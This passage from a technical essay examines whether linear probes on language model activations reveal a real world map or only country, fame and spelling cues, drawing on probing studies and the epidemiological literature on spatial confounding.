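The country-mean predictor turns this share into a benchmark. It receives the true country of each test place and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places, so its prediction is the same for Lyon and Lille. Its $R^2$ is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for the Llama-2-7B probe on both. The comparison slightly favors the predictor, because the probe must infer the country from the name. Still, a score of 0.88, or even 0.95, is possible without any information about where places lie within their countries.

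These numbers are less impressive than they look, because coarse grouping alone can give a high $R^2$. If places were spread evenly from south to north, we could divide the range into $k$ equal bands and predict the middle of the correct band for every place. The variance left within the bands would be $1/k^2$ of the total, so three bands would give an $R^2$ of 0.89 and five would give 0.96. Real places are not spread evenly, but the example shows how little detail a score in this range requires.

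Reynolds's work on aggregation helps explain why countries retain so much information. Merging areas loses less information when the variable has strong spatial autocorrelation, because the merged values are already similar. Few variables are smoother than latitude and longitude, which change steadily across space.

### Order within countries

To remove differences between countries from the score, Barenholtz computed a within-country correlation, subtracting each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates of the test places and then correlating what was left. A predictor that uses only the country scores 0, because its predictions don't vary within a country. The Llama-2-7B probe scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

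How much does that contribute to $R^2$? Call the total variance in latitude 100 units, of which 96 lie between countries and 4 within them. A correlation of $r$ can account for at most $r^2$ of the variance, so the ordering within countries is worth at most

$$0.35^2\times 4=0.49$$

or about half a unit out of 100. For longitude, it is 0.23² × 3, or 0.16 of a unit. Even a probe that arranged every town in every country perfectly would gain at most 4 units for doing so. $R^2$ on a world map is therefore a very poor instrument for detecting a detailed map.

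However, the 0.35 should not be compared with a perfect 1, because random error alone lowers the within-country correlation. Suppose a probe returns each place's true latitude plus a random error with a constant variance of 12 units. Its predictions reflect real locations, and its $R^2$ is 0.88, like Llama's. Within countries, its predictions have a variance of 16 units, of which 4 come from real differences between places and 12 from error. The within-country correlation is then √(4/16), or 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.45 for longitude. The Llama probe falls short of both, especially for longitude, but a low within-country correlation is partly what one should expect from any probe with errors this large.

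A further test by Barenholtz suggests that the errors are not an even blur. The test replaced every prediction with the average prediction for that place's true country, which discards all ordering within countries. $R^2$ rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences between the probe's predictions within a country reduced accuracy overall. The latitude figures imply that predictions within a country were scattered about one and a half times as widely as the places themselves.

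Mistakes about countries could produce this scatter. If a French village has an English-looking name, a probe may shift its predicted location towards England or North America. This appears in the within-country calculation as a large error in the village's position relative to other French places, although the error comes from getting the country partly wrong.

### What remains when the country is gone

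Unlike the evidence so far, the next experiment favours a map over country labels. Barenholtz removed country identity from the activations themselves by using a regression to predict each activation from the place's country and subtracting the prediction. In effect, this subtracts the average activation for French places from each French place's activation, and likewise for every other country. The subtraction removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations. Barenholtz then trained a new probe on the remainder.

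The table gives the results for latitude and longitude, in that order.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$, full activations | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Correlation within continents | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.33 |
| Correlation within countries | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| $R^2$ of new probe, country removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| Correlation within countries, new probe | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.49 |

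With the country removed, the new probe orders places within countries much better than the old one did, though $R^2$ alone would suggest that the map had been destroyed. Without country information, the probe can only account for variation within countries. It therefore explains 0.55² × 4, or about 1.2, of the 100 units of variance, which is an $R^2$ of 0.01.

Why didn't the first probe find this ordering, if it was in the activations all along? A regression bases its weights on how the activations and coordinates vary together. Measure both from their overall averages, and write $a_i$ for the activation of place $i$ and $\bar a_c$ for the average activation in country $c$. This shared variation also splits into two parts:

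$$\sum_i a_i y_i=\sum_c n_c\,\bar a_c\,\bar y_c+\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}(a_i-\bar a_c)(y_i-\bar y_c)$$

The first part concerns countries and the second concerns places within them. Coordinates differ far more between countries than within them, so the first part largely determines the weights. Those weights separate France from Kenya well, but they also respond to whatever makes one French name seem more typically French than another, which has little to do with how far north the place is. The regression still produces these weights because sorting countries correctly reduces the total error by much more than this scatter increases it. Subtracting the country averages from the activations removes the first part, so the new weights depend only on differences within countries.

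This is the best evidence in the group analyses that the activations hold more than country labels, but it does not establish that the model has a map. If the model has a yes-or-no feature for each state or province, a probe can weight these features by latitude, as in the earlier example with countries, and order places within countries quite well. Gurnee and Tegmark could not rule out this hierarchy of region features.

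Their results for the United States have the same problem. All the places in that dataset are in one country, so country labels cannot explain the $R^2$ of 0.80 for Llama-2-7B, but state labels might. If the country were a seven-by-seven grid of equal square states, knowing the state would leave only 1/49 of the variance in location unexplained, for an $R^2$ of 0.98. Real states are very unequal in size, but a state-mean predictor could still easily exceed 0.80. Barenholtz's group analysis covers only the world places, so it does not test whether state labels explain the United States result.

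The within-country correlation also depends on which countries are in the data. It pools every place's difference in degrees from its country's average, and these differences can be much larger in Russia or Canada than in Belgium, so a few very large countries have most of the influence, particularly on longitude. Barenholtz's test set has 273 "countries", more than there are sovereign states, so the labels presumably include territories and other units. Counting Greenland separately from Denmark, for example, would move a lot of variance from within countries to between them. Static word vectors can also predict part of the ordering that remains after removing the country.

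### Census areas that do not add up

The choice of unit can affect what models write as well as what probes recover. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked language models for the populations of census areas in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. A tract's population is the sum of its block groups' populations, so a model's answers can be checked for consistency without the true figures. Each question was sent in a separate call and gave the type of area, its census code, a short description, a point inside it and its land area.

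The first study covered 30 tracts and their 89 block groups. Averaged over three runs, the block-group answers of OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol differed from its tract answers by a median of 12.0%, and those of xAI's grok-4.7 differed by a median of 12.6%. Random variation between runs would explain only about 5% or 6%. Seven other combinations of model and reasoning effort also failed the test. More reasoning made gpt-6.1-sol's answers more repeatable but no more consistent between scales.

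Shah and colleagues then tested three OpenAI models on 300 tracts, with the predictions and tests fixed in advance. Sixty of these tracts have only one block group, which covers exactly the same land and residents as the tract itself, so the two prompts differ only in the type, code and description they give. Yet the models' estimates were a median of 17%, 27% and 29% lower when the prompt called the area a block group. Two of the models typically answered about 1,220 people for the block group, which is almost exactly the median for block groups in the county, although the median population of these 60 areas was 1,526.

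This suggests that the models pull uncertain estimates towards a typical size for that kind of area. In an extreme case, a model might answer 1,200 for every block group and 4,000 for every tract. Two block groups would then add up to 2,400, which is less than the tract, while six would add up to 7,200, which is more. The real answers follow a milder version of this pattern. The block groups' population estimates added up to 2% to 12% less than the tract estimate in tracts with two block groups, and 24% to 44% more in tracts with six or seven.

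These inconsistent answers do not necessarily mean that the models lack a coherent internal map. Shah and colleagues fitted ordinary regressions that used each area's size and location to estimate its population, one area at a time. These regressions had exact coordinates as inputs but were about as inconsistent as the best language models. Any method that estimates areas one at a time and leans towards typical values will have this problem, however accurate its geographic information is. The study also does not test whether a model can locate a place from its name, because the prompts supplied the coordinates and the question was about population.

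The behaviour is evidence against the idea that the models look up published counts for tracts and block groups, because those counts would add up. All three models in the larger study gave Cook County's exact 2020 population every time, but almost none of their answers for the smaller areas matched the census. The models can still use the fact that block groups make up a tract. When a single prompt listed a tract with all its block groups, the answers nearly always added up, because the models produced a total and divided it.

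Adding up the answers for individual block groups also gave better tract estimates than asking about the tract directly. For gpt-6.1-sol, the typical error fell from a factor of 1.20 to 1.14. The block-group answers contained information that the tract answer lacked, much as the refitted probe recovered an ordering that the world probe had obscured.

The label effect could also affect research on activations, because the activations for one area may differ between a prompt that says "tract" and one that says "block group", just as region names in prompts can create spatial patterns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the models in the first study, had a median error of 18.4%. Its weights are openly available, so researchers could record its activations for the same area under both labels and measure how far a probe's estimate of the location moves.

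### Testing at several scales and boundaries

The modifiable areal unit problem has no general solution. Wong describes one approach, which is to repeat an analysis with different sets of areas and report the range of results. Manley argues that the differences between these results can be informative, because they show the scales at which a pattern exists.

Researchers should report a coordinate probe's within-unit correlation next to its $R^2$, along with the score of a predictor given only the unit. They should do this for continents, countries and provinces, and repeat each test with a new probe trained after removing that unit's identity from the activations. The new probe matters because the ordinary one gave a within-country correlation of 0.35 when 0.55 was available. A correlation that falls as the units shrink doesn't rule out a map, because a blurred map would also lose accuracy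 at small scales.

Redrawing the boundaries is a better way to tell whether a probe has learned region labels or a map. The road in the earlier example has eight towns, numbered 1 to 8 by position, with the first four in region A and the rest in region B. A probe that knows only the region predicts 2.5 for every town in A and 6.5 for every town in B. It can't order the towns within either region, so its within-unit correlation is scored as 0. If we move the boundary so that one unit contains towns 1 and 2 and the other contains towns 3 to 8, the within-unit correlation rises to 0.82, because the second unit includes towns from both old regions and the probe can tell those apart. A probe that predicted the true positions would score 1 with either boundary.

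On a world map, researchers could compare a probe's scores within countries with its scores within hexagons, or random connected regions, that contain about as much variation in latitude and longitude. A probe that reads a blurred map should score about the same within hexagons as within countries. A probe that depends on country labels should score clearly better within hexagons, because many of them cross borders. Comparing provinces with province-sized hexagons could likewise reveal a probe that depends on province labels.

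## Population, fame and name frequency

Equal-sized hexagons would hold very different numbers of places, because lists of places include more from areas with more people and public attention. This imbalance affects how a probe learns and how researchers score it. The activations may also encode a place's fame, and the spelling of its name can indicate its region before the model processes the name.

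### Crowded and empty parts of the list

Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset favours well-known places in English-speaking countries because it comes from English Wikipedia and leaves out places with few page views. They warn that its surplus of British railway stations could also introduce unwanted correlations. From their United States dataset, they removed cities with fewer than 500 people. Where several places shared a name, they kept the largest only if it had at least twice as many people as the next largest.

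The world set is spread unevenly across continents. Barenholtz reports counts for the places whose names include at least one word in GloVe, a collection of static word vectors. Of these places, 9,614 are in Europe and only 2,406 are in Africa, which has about twice as many people. Oceania has 3,526, although fewer than 50 million people live there.

Ridge regression minimises the total squared error over all training places, so Europe has about four times as much influence on the fit as Africa. The same imbalance affects the score. Write $n_r/n$ for the share of test places in region $r$, $E_r$ for the mean squared error there, and $V$ for the variance of the coordinate over all test places. Then

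$$1-R^2=\sum_r \frac{n_r}{n}\cdot\frac{E_r}{V}$$

Suppose a probe has an overall $R^2$ of 0.88 and is equally accurate everywhere. If we double every error in Africa, the mean squared error there quadruples. But Africa has only 7% of the places, so the overall $R^2$ falls just to 0.85. A probe could therefore be much worse on an entire continent with little change in its overall score.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw part of this problem and added a second measure, proximity error. For each place, it is the share of other places whose predicted positions lie closer to the true location than the place's own prediction does. A prediction that is off by 500 km therefore scores worse on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. This adjusts for density, but it makes the score depend on which places are on the list. Adding a thousand Siberian villages would worsen the score for a 500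 km error in Siberia.

A better control is an area-balanced sample. Researchers would divide the Earth into equal-area cells and either draw the same number of places from each or weight each place by one divided by the number of places in its cell. They would also report the typical error in kilometres for each region. Balancing by area brings in many little-known places from deserts and tundra, so a lower score could reflect their obscurity rather than their location. To separate the two, the sample would also need similar levels of fame in each cell. Some studies report errors by region, but no published coordinate probe appears to use an area-balanced sample.

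Newer work still samples by population. *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, 2026) fitted probes on 100 of the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France and tested them on the other 900, using Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally gave more precise coordinates, as long as their weights were not compressed to four bits. Asking the model about a city's location also made the probes clearly more accurate, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark found it made little difference.

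Because all the places are in France, country labels cannot explain these results. But many of the largest French municipalities are suburbs of Paris, and a probe that puts all those suburbs near Paris will have a small typical error. The test also does not measure how well the models can locate villages.

### Larger models and uneven errors

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) is the most detailed study of errors by region. They put nearly all the names from Gurnee and Tegmark's world places into the question "Where is X in the world?" They then fitted a ridge probe to each model, from tiny versions of BERT (an early Google model that fills in missing words) to Llama-2.

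Even the tiny models produced recognisable maps, and $R^2$ rose steadily with size in every family. But BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times larger, and the multilingual model XLM-R did worse than comparable models trained mainly on English.

Larger models have longer activations, which give a regression more inputs. To check whether this explained the improvement, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores got slightly worse. But a copy adds no new information, so this test cannot show whether extra dimensions help. Barenholtz ran a better test by compressing every model's activations to 300 numbers. Llama-2-7B then scored 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, against 0.74 and 0.78 for Pythia-2.8B, so the gap between these two models does not come from the length of their activations.

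Godey and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more geographically biased. As evidence, they use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality usually applied to incomes, to measure how unequal the probe's errors are by country and by continent. It rose with model size even though errors fell on every continent. This can happen even when every region improves by the same amount. If the mean squared error falls from 100 to 50 on one continent and from 200 to 150 on another, the Gini coefficient rises by half because the second continent's error is now three times the first's instead of twice.

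They also found larger errors in the south, particularly in smaller models, and attribute the uneven results to bias in the training text. The regression could produce some of this pattern by itself. When a linear regression has limited information, it pulls its predictions towards the average of the training places, which here lies well north of the equator. On average, its prediction for a place at latitude $y$ is roughly

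$$\bar y+R^2\,(y-\bar y)$$

For a city 60 degrees south of the average, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.5 will typically predict a location 30 degrees too far north, and a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.9 will typically be off by 6 degrees. Southern places would therefore have larger errors, and the difference would shrink in larger models, even if the activations encoded every region equally well. Training on an area-balanced set would move the average south and show how much of the pattern remains.

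To test the role of the training text, Godey and colleagues counted country names in a sample of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. Errors were somewhat smaller for places in countries named more often in the sample, though the correlation was not significant for the smallest model. A place's population did not correlate with the error. The page-view filter may have hidden an effect of fame, since it removed the most obscure places.

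The mentions were counted by country rather than by place because many place names are ambiguous. Fully, for example, is a town in Switzerland, and a simple search for it would find every "fully" in the corpus. Every place in a country therefore gets the same count. Countries mentioned often in English text probably also supply more of the places used to train the probe, so the correlation could come from what the language model learned, what the probe learned, or both.

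### Frequency inside the activations

The evidence that name frequency affects the vectors themselves is strongest for older models. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) studied country names in BERT. A country's gross domestic product correlated at 0.82 with the number of times its name appeared in the training text. Frequent names were less likely to be split into several tokens, and frequency explained 38% of the variation in the number of tokens per name.

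The vectors for frequent names were also slightly more distinct from one another. Zhou and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between country vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It averaged 0.610 among the least frequent tenth of the names and 0.582 among the most frequent tenth. France had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 21 other countries, and Haiti with 59. But frequency explained only 8% of the variation in how similar a country was to all the others, or 9% when every name appeared in identical sentences.

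An earlier study, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), found a sharper contrast. On average, North American country names passed the 0.7 threshold with 5 other countries and South American names with 31. But the study grouped Central America and the Caribbean separately, so the North American average covers only a few countries.

Frequency may affect the length of a vector as well as its direction. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that things mentioned more often in training tend to have longer activation vectors. In BERT, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.92 between the number of tokens in a country's name and the length of its vector, but this came from averaging over tokens. The correlation was +0.22 when they used only the first token. Coordinate probes usually use the last token, so neither figure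 applies to them directly.

These effects could easily produce spatial autocorrelation. Rich countries tend to have rich neighbours, and English text mentions rich countries more often. If a neuron only tracks how often a country's name appears in the training data, neighbouring places will have similar values and Moran's I will be high. The fame of towns varies more over short distances, because a famous city often has obscure suburbs. A neuron that tracks town fame might therefore have a low Moran's I within a country, even though it measures fame just as well.

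Fame is a much weaker explanation for the coordinate result. Godey and colleagues found only a borderline correlation between a country's latitude and how often its name appears (p = 0.06), and none for longitude. With 200 or more countries, that p-value implies a correlation of about 0.13 or less. A regression on a single variable can explain no more of the variation in latitude than the square of their correlation, so name frequency would account for less than 2% of the variation between countries. Fame can make a neuron look geographical and make a probe more accurate in some regions, but it can't produce an $R^2$ of 0.88 by itself.

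The more important effect may be that frequent mentions help a model link a place to its country. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether one linear formula can replace the model's own processing for a whole type of fact, such as which city is the largest in a country. The formula is

$$o\approx Ws+b$$

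where $s$ is the activation for the subject at a middle layer and $o$ is the final activation, from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix $W$ and the shift $b$ are the same for all subjects. To check the formula, they used it to edit a subject's activation and recorded how often the model's answer changed to the intended one.

The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in training, but only at 0.66 with how often the subject appeared. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo, a model with public training data, the formula worked almost perfectly for types of fact whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000. It didn't matter when in training the pairs appeared. A model could still know a fact whose pair was rare. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only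 about 21 times on average, and OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the edits worked only 44% of the time.

If places follow the same rule, a linear probe will identify the country more easily for a French town than for an equally well-known town in a country rarely mentioned in English text. However, Merullo and colleagues compared types of fact, each averaged over many subjects. They did not test whether the formula fits frequently mentioned cities better than rarely mentioned ones.

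### Removing fame from the comparison

A researcher who wants to know whether a probe relies on fame can remove it from the activations. Put the logarithm of each name's count and its number of tokens into a table $F$, with a column of ones, and subtract whatever they predict:

$$A^*=A-F(F^\top F)^{-1}F^\top A$$

A new probe fitted to $A^*$ cannot use any linear trace of frequency or token count. This is residualisation, which Barenholtz used to remove country identity. If the score barely changes, the original probe did not need this information. A large drop would be ambiguous, because frequency varies by region and removing it could also remove some information about location.

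Matching places by name frequency tests whether location error is higher in some regions only because their place names are rare in the model's training data. For instance, researchers could compare Kenyan and Canadian towns that are mentioned equally often and whose names have the same number of tokens. If the difference in error disappears, frequency is a likely cause; otherwise, something else about the regions, the places used to train the probe, or the probe itself must be responsible.

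Both controls need good counts. Merullo and colleagues released a tool that searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text for some 10,000 terms in roughly a day, using 900 processors. Counting tens of thousands of place names should therefore be practical for models with open training data, including Pythia. Meta has not released Llama-2's training text, so researchers would need a substitute such as Wikipedia page views. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their training text, shows that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicts a model's performance better than page views do. LMEnt also searches for specific entities rather than strings of letters, which would help with place names like Fully that are also ordinary words.

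No published study of coordinate probes appears to match places on frequency or to remove frequency and token count from the activations. Barenholtz comes closest, with a rough split between places that have a vector in Wikipedia2Vec, a collection of static vectors for Wikipedia articles, and places that do not. On Llama-2-7B, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude in the first group, and 0.70 and 0.71 in the second. On Pythia-2.8B, $R^2$ fell by a similar amount, from 0.77 and 0.81 to 0.59 and 0.57.

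The places without a vector are probably less well known on average, but some may lack one because their names did not match an article title. The test set also has only 695 of them, and their coordinates may be less spread out, which would lower $R^2$ even if the errors were the same size. The split suggests that obscure places are harder to locate, but it does not show how much of that is due to frequency.

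Researchers disagree about whether static embeddings predict population, a cruder measure of prominence. The first version of Barenholtz's paper reported that the embeddings of 100 cities did not predict their populations. The current version omits the city analysis and cites Gupta and colleagues (2015) and Konkol and colleagues (2017) as showing that such embeddings do predict population. The test on 100 cities is weak evidence against those studies because the embeddings have 300 dimensions, so a regression has more weights to estimate than cities to learn from and could easily miss a real signal. If the earlier studies are right, researchers should expect language model activations to contain information about population too.

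### Small populations and noisy rates

Epidemiologists have developed versions of Moran's I for areas with unequal populations. These versions, which might also seem useful for activations, address a problem with rates. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000. In a village of 500 people, one case produces a rate of 2 per 1,000, twice the average, and no cases produce a rate of zero. A city of 500,000 would have about 500 cases, give or take 22, so its rate will be close to the average. The most extreme rates on a map therefore tend to come from the smallest populations.

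This noise can hide a real pattern by adding to the overall variation, which is in the denominator of Moran's I. It also undermines the permutation test, which treats village and city rates as interchangeable, so the p-value can be misleading, especially where small populations are next to one another.

In 1999, Renato Assunção and Edna Reis proposed adjusting each rate before calculating the index:

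$$z_i=\frac{p_i-b}{\sqrt{a+b/x_i}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the rate in area $i$, $x_i$ is its population, $b$ is the overall rate, and $a$ estimates how much the true rates vary between areas. If $a$ is zero, a village of 500 with a rate of 2 per 1,000 gets a value of 0.7, while a city of 500,000 with a rate of 1.2 per 1,000 gets 4.5, because chance would hardly ever produce that rate in a population that large.

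Neal Oden's earlier correction, from 1995, compares each area's share of all cases with its share of the population. It also counts clustering within a single area, whereas the ordinary index only compares different areas. One town with far too many cases can therefore raise Oden's index even if the neighbouring towns are normal. This makes the index useful for finding outbreaks but less useful for testing whether neighbours are alike.

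Neither correction applies to the activation for a single place name. The activation for "Lyon" is not a rate or an average over the city's residents, and running the same prompt again gives the same vector. Adjusting it for population would add information about city size to a map that may not have contained any.

The corrections matter when researchers group places. Suppose they calculate the share of towns in each province for which a sparse autoencoder feature is active. This share is a rate, and $x_i$ should be the number of towns in the province, not the number of people. A province with three towns will have a noisier share than one with 300. If the researchers average a neuron's values instead, they can use the same adjustment with $\sigma^2/n_i$ in place of $b/x_i$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between towns within a province and $n_i$ is the number of towns. Oden's index requires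 counts of cases, so it would suit only features that are either on or off.

Activations for rare names may still be less reliable, because the model has had fewer examples to learn from. Census figures would not correct for this. Researchers could estimate the uncertainty by placing each name in many sentences and measuring how much its activation changes.

### What the letters give away

Spelling has the most evidence of the explanations related to names. The ending "-ham", from an Old English word for a homestead, suggests England, as does "-by". Hamburg also starts with the letters "ham", but the four-letter sequence "Hamb" distinguishes it from Nottingham, which contains "gham". A regression can learn many such clues from tens of thousands of training names without any other knowledge of geography.

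Garg's spelling baseline scored 0.61 on the world places, with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.62. It used the same strings as the language model and the same training and test places.

Barenholtz tested a related baseline, the fixed vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The table compares these vectors with the letter counts and with Llama-2-7B's activations after processing. Paired figures are for latitude and longitude. Garg's result is for both coordinates together and covers a slightly different set of test places.

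| What the regression receives | $R^2$ | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Letter sequences in the name | 0.61 | not reported |
| Input vector of the last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Average input vector of all tokens | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Activation after processing | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |

The last token alone gives a score of about 0.5. Letter counts are a cleaner baseline for spelling, because training has shaped the token's vector, and the vector for "shire" may already reflect the English contexts in which that token appears. On the world map, the activations beat all three baselines.

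Within countries, spelling might account for some of the ordering that Barenholtz recovered after removing country identity from the activations. Names beginning with "Plou-" are typical of Brittany in the far west of France, and Welsh names are easy to tell from English ones within the United Kingdom. No published study appears to have tested this by scoring a letters-only baseline within countries.

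It would also help to fit one regression on both the letter counts and the activations, and measure how much better they predict together than the letter counts do alone. Garg used this approach on a model trained to play the board game Othello and on small models trained to combine study results, but not on places. Comparing the two scores, 0.61 and 0.88, doesn't show how much of the probe's information is also in the spelling.

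Invented names offer a more direct test. If a probe puts a fictional "Oltersby" in eastern England, it must be relying on the name's form, because the model has never read about such a town. A person might reasonably make the same guess. Researchers could then compare the predictions for many invented names ending in "-by" with the prediction for Grimsby, a real port on the Lincolnshire coast. If the prediction for Grimsby is consistently closer to the coast than the others, the model has probably learned something about the town that the name's ending does not reveal.

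## Spatial confounding: location or things that vary with location

A model can learn more about Grimsby than its spelling without learning its position. Text about the town mentions cold weather, English speakers and a fishing port, and each narrows down where the town could be. A probe could combine many such clues to estimate latitude and longitude. Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty because pollution, income, diet and disease all follow regional patterns, and any one of them can be a proxy for another.

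### How an effect of zero becomes 0.8

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether air pollution harms health. Paciorek (2010), in *The Importance of Scale for Spatial-Confounding Bias and Precision*, writes the health outcome at place $i$ as

$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_x X(s_i)+\beta_z Z(s_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

where $s_i$ is the location, $X$ is pollution, $Z$ is something that nobody measured, such as poverty, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. If the researcher leaves out $Z$, the estimated slope for pollution is on average

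$$\beta_x+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_z}{\sigma_x}\,\beta_z$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between pollution and poverty, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_z$ are their standard deviations. If pollution has no effect ($\beta_x=0$), poverty has an effect of 1, $\sigma_x=\sigma_z$, and $\rho=0.8$, then the estimated effect of pollution is 0.8, all of it due to poverty.

The usual spatial regression puts an unknown smooth surface $g$ in the place of the missing variable:

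$$Y_i=\beta_0+\beta_x X(s_i)+g(s_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Statisticians call $g$ a spatial random effect. The fitting procedure penalizes rough surfaces, so $g$ takes similar values at nearby places. Many researchers hope that $g$ will absorb any smooth influence they failed to measure. Paciorek proves that $g$ does not do this when pollution and poverty vary over the same distances, and the average estimate is still 0.8. The procedure penalizes variation assigned to $g$ but not variation assigned to $X$, so it attributes to $X$ whatever both could explain. But without the penalty, $g$ could take any shape, and the model would fit equally well with pollution removed.

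The result changes if pollution and poverty vary over different distances. Suppose pollution has two parts of equal variance, one that correlates with poverty at 0.8 and one that is unrelated to it. An ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.4, but comparing only neighbouring places can lower or raise it. If the unrelated part changes from street to street while poverty and the related part barely change, neighbours differ only in harmless, unrelated pollution, and the slope falls to about zero. If the unrelated part is regional and the related part is local, neighbours differ only in the part that correlates with poverty, and the slope rises to 0.8.

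In simulations, Paciorek found that spatial regression likewise reduced the bias only if the exposure varied on a finer scale than the confounder. When the confounder varied on the finer scale, spatial regression could do worse than ordinary regression. In a real study of black carbon and birth weight, controlling for large-scale variation appeared to reduce the bias but made the estimate less certain.

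### Stomach cancer in Slovenia

In a single data set, adding a surface can change the estimated slope considerably. The standard example is stomach cancer in Slovenia, where poorer municipalities have higher rates. When Brian Reich, James Hodges and Vesna Zadnik added a spatial random effect in 2006, the association with socio-economic status almost disappeared. In *Adding Spatially-Correlated Errors Can Mess Up the Fixed Effect You Love* (2010), Hodges and Reich argued that the surface should not change the slope if researchers add it only because neighbouring errors are alike and they want accurate uncertainty estimates.

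Their remedy, restricted spatial regression, splits $g$ into a part that a linear function of the exposure could reproduce and a remainder, and sets the first part to zero. The method therefore attributes to the exposure everything that the exposure and the surface could both explain. *Evaluating recent methods to overcome spatial confounding* (2022) points out that this implicitly assumes no unmeasured variable overlaps with the measured one. In the pollution example, poverty does overlap, and the method returns 0.8.

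Khan and Calder (2019), in *Restricted Spatial Regression Methods*, prove that restricted spatial regression always gives the same estimated slope as a regression with no spatial term. Its uncertainty intervals are often narrower than the non-spatial regression's, although its supporters expected wider ones. The spatial surface explains some of the leftover variation, which reduces the estimated error, so researchers become more confident in an estimate that is no better. Khan and Calder conclude that researchers would do better with the non-spatial model, which is also much faster. In one comparison they cite, it took under a minute, while a restricted model took over six hours.

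*Re-thinking Spatial Confounding in Spatial Linear Mixed Models* (2023) recounts that Dale Zimmerman and Jay Ver Hoef called the restricted approach "bad statistical practice". Jonathan Bradley still defends it, arguing that the criticism comes from misreading what the restricted slope estimates.

Dupont, Wood and Augustin (2020), in *Spatial+*, change the exposure instead of the surface. They predict the exposure from location with a smooth function, then replace the exposure in the spatial regression with the residuals, the local variation that the function misses. Papadogeorgou (2021), in *Discussion of the manuscript*, stresses that the method needs an exposure that is not completely spatial. If location fixes the exposure exactly, the residuals are zero and the exposure's effect cannot be estimated.

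*Spatial Confounding* (Pim, Prates and Carvalho, 2026) compares these methods on several real data sets. In its analysis of Slovenia, a common spatial model weakened the association with socio-economic status only moderately, but Spatial+ shrank it almost to zero. Socio-economic status varies smoothly across the country, so most of the association was in the part that Spatial+ removes. A near-zero estimate from Spatial+ could mean either that status doesn't matter or that the method removed the evidence that it does.

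Smoking causes lung cancer, and in their Pennsylvania data an ordinary regression across counties found a strong link. Adding a spatial random effect weakened the link so much that the interval may include zero. Restricted regression and Spatial+ both recovered it here. An analyst who trusted the random-effect model could have dismissed a real effect because it had a regional pattern.

### One term, several problems

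These methods disagree partly because statisticians use "spatial confounding" to mean different things. In 1993 David Clayton and colleagues wrote of "confounding by location" in a study of lung cancer in Sardinia. Reich and Hodges mean that the exposure and the random effect can explain the same variation, so adding the random effect changes the slope. Paciorek means an unmeasured variable that biases the slope. A method that returns 0.8 in the pollution example succeeds by Reich and Hodges's definition, because 0.8 is the non-spatial estimate, but fails by Paciorek's, because the true effect is zero.

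*Re-thinking Spatial Confounding in Spatial Linear Mixed Models* warns that a remedy for one kind of confounding can distort results more than an ordinary spatial regression does. Connor Donegan disputes the history given in recent papers, objecting that they attribute their own criticism of spatial models to Clayton's article.

*Disentangling spatial interference and spatial confounding biases in causal inference* (2026) calls the definition of spatial confounding debatable and uses a causal one, in which it is the bias from an unmeasured common cause of the exposure and the outcome that has a spatial pattern. *Identifiability of Treatment Effects with Unobserved Spatially Varying Confounders* (2026) distinguishes two ways to model such a cause. If it is a fixed function of location, comparing cases at the same location removes the bias, even if the cause is unknown. If it is partly random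 given the location, researchers need stronger assumptions. Either way, as Pim and colleagues explain, the exposure has to vary among cases at the same location for a comparison to be possible.

### From diseases to activations

In all these studies location is a nuisance that brings other causes along with it. For a coordinate probe, location is the target, and nobody supposes that a model's activations cause a city's latitude. The two problems line up better if we turn the probe round and treat the activation as the outcome:

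$$a_i=B s_i+C m_i+e_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation for place $i$, $s_i$ is its coordinates, $m_i$ is a list of attributes such as temperature and language, and $B$ and $C$ are weight matrices. $B$ is nonzero if the activations encode position separately from the attributes, and zero if they encode only the attributes. Leaving out $m_i$ repeats the mistake with poverty. If temperature and southward position correlate at 0.8 and have equal variance, a neuron that tracks temperature with a weight of 1 and ignores position will seem to track how far south a city is with a slope of 0.8.

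Temperature is not a confounder here in the strict causal sense, because it does not cause a city's latitude. Latitude affects temperature, which affects what people write about the city. Adjusting for temperature therefore tests whether the activations encode position beyond what climate explains. Whatever the result, location surely influenced the activations.

### A map made of temperature, language and wealth

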